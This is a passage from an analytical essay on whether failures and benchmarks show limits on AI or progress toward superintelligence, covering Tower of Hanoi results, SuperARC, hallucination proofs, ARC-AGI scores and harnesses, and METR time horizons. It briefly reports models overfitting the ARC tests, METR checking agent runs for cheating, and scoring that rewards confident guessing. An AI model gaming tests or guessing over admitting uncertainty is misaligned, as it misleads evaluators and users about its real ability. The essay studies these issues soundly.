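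Lawsen's third point was that models could solve a 15-disk tower, which needs 32,767 moves, if asked for a program that prints the moves. Several did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics. The Apple team replied that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. Both points are fair, because the models could produce a correct general solution but could not reliably carry one out by hand. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for a 10-disk tower without a mistake either.

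Accuracy can also collapse on harder puzzles without any change in the error rate per move. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and about 0.003% for ten. On a graph this looks like a sudden drop. (Yann LeCun, discussed in a later section, uses similar arithmetic to argue against language models in general.) The calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. It also doesn't fit all of Apple's data, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. It also doesn't explain why the models wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles.

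The modest finding that survives is that the reasoning models of early 2025 lost track of long routines, even routines they had been given. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a very small model, running without a reasoning mode. On a seven-disk tower, it made 22 correct moves and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is illegal. It carried on and announced at move 63 that it had finished, though the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. All these results come from models of 2025 or earlier. A 2026 agent that can run code can run the short program and copy out the result, which would show that the system can solve the puzzle but not whether the language model inside it has become better at following a routine.

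### SuperARC

A more ambitious argument from failure rests on a test meant to measure the distance to superintelligence. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2026), proposes judging a system by how well it compresses data. The name refers to the ARC puzzles, a well-known test of abstract reasoning. The group's leader, Hector Zenil of King's College London, thinks of science as compression. A theory of planetary motion, for example, replaces long tables of positions with a few rules that also predict positions nobody has recorded yet.

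In the underlying mathematics, the complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, whereas a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. No program can compute this quantity for every string, so Zenil's group estimates it. They ran a huge number of tiny programs and recorded their outputs, and they count a string as simple if many of those programs produced it. They cut longer strings into blocks and add up the estimates for each block, with an adjustment for repeated blocks.

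In the main test, the researchers gave language models short strings of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. They sorted the answers into four groups: correct formulas that capture some structure, correct answers that only list where the 1s are, correct answers that only copy the string, and wrong answers. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers in the three correct groups. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the formulas are simple compared with the strings they reproduce. The results include these:

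| System | Real formula | List of positions | Copy | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own method | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0 | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.000 |

Fifteen of the 28 language models in the full ranking, including most of the newest, got every answer wrong. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil agreed with the suggestion that developers are tuning their models for tests built around human intelligence, at the expense of something deeper.

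The table suggests a simpler explanation, that a row of zeros may reflect how a model responded to the prompt more than what it could do. Any of these models can copy a short string, but a model that attempts a real formula and gets it wrong scores below one that makes no attempt. GPT-4.5 came top among the language models even though it listed positions every time and never found a real formula. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper and weaker version of GPT-4o, beat the larger model by copying every string. The team used the simplest possible prompt and gave no examples. It had announced the test in April 2025, according to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), and added the newest models later. The drop from 0.042 to zero is therefore weak evidence that the newer models are worse at the task, though none of this proves that they are better.

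The scale has other problems. If a string has no pattern, copying it is about the best possible answer under the theory itself, yet copying earns at most one hundredth of a point. The main ranking also leaves out sequences of whole numbers, the part of the test on which the models did best, because the researchers reasonably suspected that the models had memorised familiar sequences. The perfect score went to the group's own method, which is closely related to the tool that measures complexity in the scoring, and the paper says that this method comes out on top "by design".

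The disagreement about the models is narrower than the scores suggest. Hernández-Espinosa and his co-authors distinguish sharply between statistical pattern-matching and finding the program behind the data, and conclude that further progress requires combining pattern-matching with symbolic methods, which work by explicit rules. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* treats the two as less distinct, arguing that training a network to predict the next token on many different tasks also teaches it, in effect, to weigh rival explanations of a new sequence. Zenil told Nautilus that those who trust in pattern-matching and more data had turned out to be "more right than I believed at the beginning". He credits recent solutions of old mathematical problems to systems that combine language models with symbolic tools.

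Zenil also uses "superintelligence" in an unusual sense. In the interview he defined it as a system that is flawless at extracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. Bostrom's definition requires an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, but doesn't require it to be flawless in any of them. Zenil's definition covers far fewer abilities but sets a much stricter standard for them. The paper presents its own compression method as a representative of superintelligence, though on Bostrom's definition a program that finds patterns in strings and can't hold a conversation is narrow AI. A machine that outperformed every scientist, lawyer and general would fail Zenil's definition if it missed one pattern in one string. No machine can meet that definition taken literally, because no program can find the shortest description of every string.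 A low score on SuperARC is evidence about one kind of abstraction, and the paper itself says that a system could excel at the test and still lack common sense or social intelligence.

### Proofs that language models must err

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that language models will always produce falsehoods, called hallucinations. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) assume that a model is a computable function that answers every question, and that some computable function gives the single correct answer to every question. They define a model as hallucinating if it gets at least one question wrong however much training it has had.

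Their proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some family, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answers, f, so that f(s₀) differs from h₀'s answer to s₀, f(s₁) from h₁'s answer to s₁, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the answers of all the models up to hᵢ, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

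The proof is sound, but it shows only that for any model there is some possible truth that the model gets wrong. It doesn't show that the truth about chemistry or French history is like that, since Xu and his co-authors construct f specifically to disagree with the models. The proof assumes nothing about language models except that they are computable, so it applies to any program, including a superintelligent one. Xu and his co-authors note that their main theorem doesn't cover a model that gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine or a database, and that a model that never answers makes no errors.

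Infinitely many errors can also be a vanishingly small share of all answers. A system that failed only on questions numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would fail infinitely often, but on just one in a thousand of the first million questions, and on a smaller fraction as the number of questions grew. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this kind of point in the title of their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

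The more informative result concerns how often models err. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the observation that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Any model can serve as a classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. If that classifier is wrong at rate c, on a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, then the rate at which the model generates errors is at least

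2c − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For instance, if c is 10%, |V|/|E| is 0.005 and δ is 0.01, the model must produce errors at least 18.5% of the time.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A person's name doesn't reveal the date, so a model has to memorize it, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Kalai and his co-authors show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that fits the data reasonably well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining, even if the data contain no mistakes. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors but fail at the prediction task it was trained for.

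The authors, three of whom work at OpenAI, don't conclude that hallucination is unavoidable in a finished product. They blame its persistence partly on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, a guess with probability p of being right would score 2p − 1 on average, so guessing would raise the expected score only when p was above one half. Kalai's team recommends fixing this by changing how the main tests are scored instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

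*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts whatever the source of the training documents contains as a fact and anything else as a hallucination. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. By that standard, a correct proof of a new theorem is a hallucination. The definition is convenient for mathematics, but it matters a great deal for superintelligence because a lower bound on "hallucinations" in this sense is partly a lower bound on originality.

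A proof that a system must sometimes err doesn't rule out superhuman performance. Human experts err often, and Deep Blue lost one of its six games against Kasparov in 1997 but still won the match. To exclude superintelligence, a theorem would have to show that the error rate stays above the human rate across most domains, even when the system can look things up, check its work and decline to answer. Neither Xu's theorem nor Kalai's does this. Checking is especially useful in mathematics. If a model finds a valid proof once in a hundred attempts and a proof checker rejects the other 99, the system as a whole publishes no false proofs. Where no reliable checker exists, as in most of politics or business strategy, errors get through and the error rate remains a serious objection.

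### When a failure shows a limit of the method

The likelihood ratio also applies to failures, but the claim being tested is then that a method has a lasting limit. Every solver fails the six-pair River Crossing puzzle, whatever its method, so the ratio is 1 and the failure is no evidence of such a limit. Many of the other failures are some evidence, but not strong evidence, because a clumsy prompt, a short answer limit or an odd scoring rule makes even a capable system likely to fail. Changing those conditions can show whether they caused the failure. The Tower of Hanoi result became stronger evidence when it held under a different format in Dellibarda Varela's experiment, and the SuperARC zeros would become stronger evidence if they recurred with a different prompt.

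A failure is also stronger evidence when someone predicted it from how the method works, as McCoy's team predicted GPT-4's trouble with improbable answers. Kalai's team can likewise predict which facts a pretrained model will get wrong. The Apple paper gives no comparable explanation of why accuracy should collapse at eight disks rather than eighty, so it is harder to tell whether that threshold applies to language models in general or only to one year's models. Scores on the ARC puzzles also began near zero, but they have since risen enough to show that the early failures were not a permanent limit.

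Even a well-explained limit may apply to only one part of a system. A language model that can't keep track of 1,023 moves can be given access to a computer that can. Whether the limit matters for superintelligence depends on whether a tool can do the part of the task that the model can't. A program can plainly list moves, but it is much less clear that any tool would help a model notice that a plan has gone wrong or that a question rests on a false assumption.

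A later success doesn't always mean that the cause of the failure is gone, as o1-preview's trouble with harder sorting lists showed. A new model that solves the eight-disk tower should therefore be tested on the twelve-disk one, then on a puzzle with unfamiliar rules.

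## The ARC puzzles, from near zero to near full marks

The ARC puzzles are small coloured grids. People solve each one in about half a minute, but for several years language models could solve hardly any. François Chollet, then a Google engineer, published the first set in 2019 as a test of general intelligence. By September 2026 the best models had come close to full marks on all three versions of the test, and the debate was now about what the test measures.

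### Skill and the speed of learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than its skill at a given task. Skill alone can mislead because developers can raise it to any level by building knowledge of the task into the system or supplying unlimited training data. Two pianists may play a piece equally well, one after a week's practice and the other after five years. To judge which learns faster, a teacher would need to know what each could play beforehand and how long each practised.

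Chollet's formula asks the same of machines. Leaving out its weights, it fixes a level of skill and averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

The numerator is larger when a task differs more from what the system has encountered before. If two systems start with negligible knowledge and one needs ten times as much experience to reach the same skill, its score is a tenth of the other's.

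A test of intelligence in this sense has to resist memorisation, because a system that recalls a stored answer shows skill without learning anything new.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention learning. A machine that learned slowly and wastefully but ended up far better than people at nearly everything would meet his definition, even though it would be unimpressive by Chollet's.

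### From still grids to games without instructions

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes one in which the solver draws a line between the single blue squares, and any rectangle the line crosses turns blue. Solving it takes only basic ideas, such as what counts as an object, and no vocabulary or schooling. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve the next.

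| Version | What the solver faces | Early score of a leading model | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | still grids, about 30 seconds each for people | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | above 90% (by July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | still grids with several steps or interacting rules, about 300 seconds each | about 3% (o3, May 2025) | above 90% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | unfamiliar games with no instructions | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

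The first version took the longest to beat. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded and which now runs the tests, gives the history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%, using systems that trained further while taking the test. The scores of ordinary language models rose only from 0% to 5% in four years, according to Chollet, whom Willison quotes. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

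Scores dropped on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. OpenAI's o3 scored only 3%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The best competition entry of 2025 reached 24%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90% on both of the first two versions, Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

ARC-AGI-3 changed the format. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, form a theory of the game, guess its goal and plan. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the machine takes a, the level is worth

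(h / a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the human. A machine that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the first carries only one fifteenth of the marks. ARC Prize also stops a run at five times the human count, so a system that finished only the first level of every such game, as slowly as the rules allow, would score about 0.3%. The launch scores were in that region, which means that the models were barely getting past the tutorial.

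The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best launch score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The human standard was then the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize later adopted a standard closer to the median, and its revised paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the test's usual conditions. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists benchmarks from OpenAI's charts, and ARC-AGI-3 is not among them.

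ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games because it included only games that at least two of ten testers finished. Many testers failed at individual games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Alberto's figure of over 90% for people therefore looks much too high.

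### Were language models a detour?

In 2024 Chollet said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models. On this view, language models diverted the field's effort from AGI, because they offered more and more stored skill but little ability to handle anything new. Chollet doubted that language models alone would solve ARC, though he called the question an empirical one.

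When o3 arrived, Chollet called its result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". In January 2025 he added on Bluesky that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows a system has more than zero ability to adapt to the unfamiliar, but reveals little about how close it is to human intelligence. He kept his view of scaling, and the summary of his talk later that year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), begins with the claim that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

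These positions are consistent, because o3 was more than a larger GPT-4o. It reasoned at length before answering. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that models without this step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so Chollet's doubts about pretraining alone have held up well. His charge of a detour has not. The systems that went on to solve his puzzles are language models with further training, and it is hard to call a road a detour when it led to the place in question. (One could still argue that another road would have been quicker, but nobody can check that.)

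The same paper argues for a new distinction: reasoning models do well only where they have enough knowledge of a field and a program can check their answers, whereas human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of the field. This contrast seems overstated, since a doctor reasons much better about symptoms than about engines. But the distinction explains why ARC-AGI-3 uses games unlike anything the designers could find elsewhere.

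### One model, two scores

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the software around the model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It supplies everything needed to solve the game, but between moves it carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses conversations that grow too long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

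| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two famous numbers come from different effort settings. When the setting is the same, the adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* supports the claim in its title with the bottom row, where Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort easily beats Astra with maximum effort and no adapter. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard conditions, so it should be compared with Astra's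 62.7%.

But the harness can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already tried much the same settings on the older model. In July it found that the official software discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest part of the record when the text grew too long. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. If these features did all the work, Sol should have come near 100% too. Instead it scored less than half as much as Astra, and on easier games, since ARC Prize makes its private set harder than the public one. (The difference between the sets also undermines the claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol's 38.3% was on the public set, whereas Opus 5's 30.2% was an official score on private games.)

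So the model and the harness both matter, and the dispute is about which kinds of help are fair. Chollet, in a reply quoted by The Decoder, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings open to all users if testers report them along with the cost. An earlier experiment shows why he rules out tailored harnesses. With a harness built by researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had in effect put part of their own solution into the software.

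The Provider Adapter passes Chollet's test, since remembering one's own reasoning is useful for almost any long task. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary and inaccessible to rivals, while TNW says that any developer can use the features. Both can be true, because developers can use the features with OpenAI's models but rivals can't run their own models through them. The adapter also brings Astra's conditions closer to those of the human testers, who did not forget their plans after every key press. However, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, lists memory among the new capabilities that the games would demand, and a model that must decide what to write down faces a harder memory test than one whose software keeps everything.

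The 62.7% score is therefore better for comparing models, while the 99.9% score, which the model and its memory achieved together, is better for judging what people can do with Astra. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* also reports nearly full marks for the weaker Opus 5 inside the company's own harness. That figure is self-reported, and ARC Prize warns against treating such scores as evidence of progress towards AGI.

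### What a fallen test is evidence of

Models may now score well on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 because they have gained the ability the tests were meant to measure, or because the tests measure it less well than their makers believed. There is good evidence for the second explanation. ARC Prize itself thinks that the leading models overfitted both tests, meaning that they learned features of these puzzles that don't carry over to other problems. A laboratory can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

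Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained on ARC data alone. Training it and running it on the public evaluation puzzles took a little over four hours on one graphics chip, and it got about 76% right. That is close to the score that made o3 famous, though on a different set of puzzles. The network is a narrow system, and it got only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Its result shows that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 is possible without general intelligence, much as Deep Blue showed for chess, but it doesn't show that o3 used the same shortcuts. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned its rule well enough to reuse it in closely related ones.

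The case for a real ability is stronger with ARC-AGI-3. The designers made the private games differ in kind from the public ones, so practice on the published examples should help less. Astra's notes also suggest that it was working out how the games function. It devised a compact algebraic shorthand as it played, and used it to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says that once a frontier model understands a game, the model generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

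That efficiency is measured only in moves within the game. The scoring rule ignores thinking and training, though Chollet's definition would count training as experience. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra practised on. The 99.9% run cost an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, compared with roughly $13 for a human tester before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

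If ARC-AGI-3 measures something general, a big gain on it should come with gains on other tests. The evidence so far is mixed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% against Sol's 65.7% and took about half the time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. But TNW reports that Astra at first scored the same as the model it replaced on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. An eightfold gain on ARC-AGI-3 with no gain on a broad index suggests that much of the improvement was specific to exploring and remembering. Those abilities are useful, and earlier models lacked them, but they are narrower than general intelligence.

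People drew much larger conclusions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that future observers might date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. It also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic and have fixed goals.

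ARC Prize could be accused of moving the goalposts, since it has now answered each success with a new or planned test, and its own paper calls the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target". In its defence, it said when ARC-AGI-3 came out that full marks would not prove AGI, so it did not invent that reservation after the test was beaten. Its definition of AGI also requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which no collection of grid games could establish. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had warned of the opposite danger, that ARC might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. But ARC Prize put "AGI" in the name of its test and says that its leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level intelligence, so it has little reason to complain when people take a score of 99.9% to mean that models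 are very close.

The low starting scores can mislead as much as the high final ones. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so each new version begins near zero by design, and a score of 0.50% doesn't measure how models compare with human intelligence overall. How long each version lasts is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months, though Chollet had expected it to last about a year. Some of the speed may come from laboratories focusing on a famous benchmark, but the shrinking intervals also suggest that simple tasks which people can do and AI can't are getting harder to find. In his post on o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise such tasks any more.

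Even that would fall well short of showing superintelligence, because a test that ordinary people can pass can't measure ability far beyond theirs. ARC Prize says it is considering how its next tests could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Most people would fail at both, so such tests would lose the feature that made ARC persuasive, which is that ordinary people can pass it.

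## Measuring how long a task AI can finish, and extending the trend

To estimate when superintelligence might arrive, people measure AI progress over several years and extend the trend. In the best-known early attempt, the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence by the end of the decade.

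### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, in what he called effective compute. *Situational awareness summarized part 1* explains that this puts different kinds of progress into one unit. A company gains one order of magnitude by training a model with ten times as much computing power, or by finding an algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power. *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's notice of a talk he gave there, gives growth rates of about half an order of magnitude a year for both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, or tenfold a year combined. He added gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing a model's handicaps, as when developers turn a chatbot into an agent.

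Aschenbrenner (2024), in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, wrote that models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected effective compute to grow by another three to six orders of magnitude by 2027, and therefore expected another jump in ability of about the same size.

The last step is weak because effective compute measures the inputs to a model, while the school grades are an impression of its abilities. The count doesn't show that the next 10,000-fold increase will improve models as much as the last one did, or that such an increase would take a model from the level of a high-school student to that of an expert.

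His predictions have a mixed record so far. Chatbots became agents, as he expected. The shortage of training data, which he saw as a serious reason for doubt, hasn't stopped progress, partly because reinforcement learning depends much less on such data. He also expected the US government to nationalise AGI research, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, but it hasn't taken over the laboratories, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently sold shares to the public. Whether AGI will arrive by 2027 is still open, and will depend on how AGI is defined.

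### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the output instead. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, models soon get nearly everything right on most tests, and scores on the next test aren't comparable, so these tests can't show a long trend. METR therefore put all tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

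METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The staff collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a scoring rule that a program can apply. They pay professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. (*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that METR paid extra for speed or success and stopped people after eight hours.) Then they run each model six times on every task, inside a harness, and check the runs for cheating. Finally, they fit a curve for each model, which one can write as

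P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, and the fitting procedure picks the h and b that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

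A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. For example, GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

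| Model | Released | 50% horizon | METR's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
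| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours |

The values from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. They predate a correction that METR made in March 2026. On the enlarged set, the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. On the old set, it doubled every 165 days from 2023 and every 109 days from 2024, so changing the tasks shortened the measured doubling times for those periods by about a fifth.

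Many people now use a doubling time of about four months, and a different measure gives a similar figure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the research group Epoch AI puts recent progress at 14 points a year, and OpenAI gets 16.4 on its own version of the index. Those rates imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, respectively.

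In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models of that autumn. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated that estimate from Anthropic's internal capability index.

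### From sixteen hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)), which is about 14 months at a four-month doubling time and 24 months at seven. Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, the horizon would reach a working month in mid-2027 or spring 2028. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after about seven doublings, in autumn 2028 or mid-2030.

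Recent forecasts of this kind have tended to be too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Another group had measured horizons for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning, and its median forecast was that these could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon under this restriction at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

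An AI with a month-long horizon would still not be a superintelligence. It would complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a month, which falls far short of Bostrom's definition in both level and breadth. METR's scale can't measure superintelligence, because it rates each task by how long a person takes to finish it. That excludes tasks such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to do for more than 160 years. A month-long horizon matters more for what might follow, because a company could run thousands of such agents at once to develop better AI, as a later section discusses.

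### How firm the numbers are

The starting point of the calculation is very uncertain. METR's David Rein says, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the set gives little evidence of where its ability ends. The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, which is more than the distance from 16 hours to a month.

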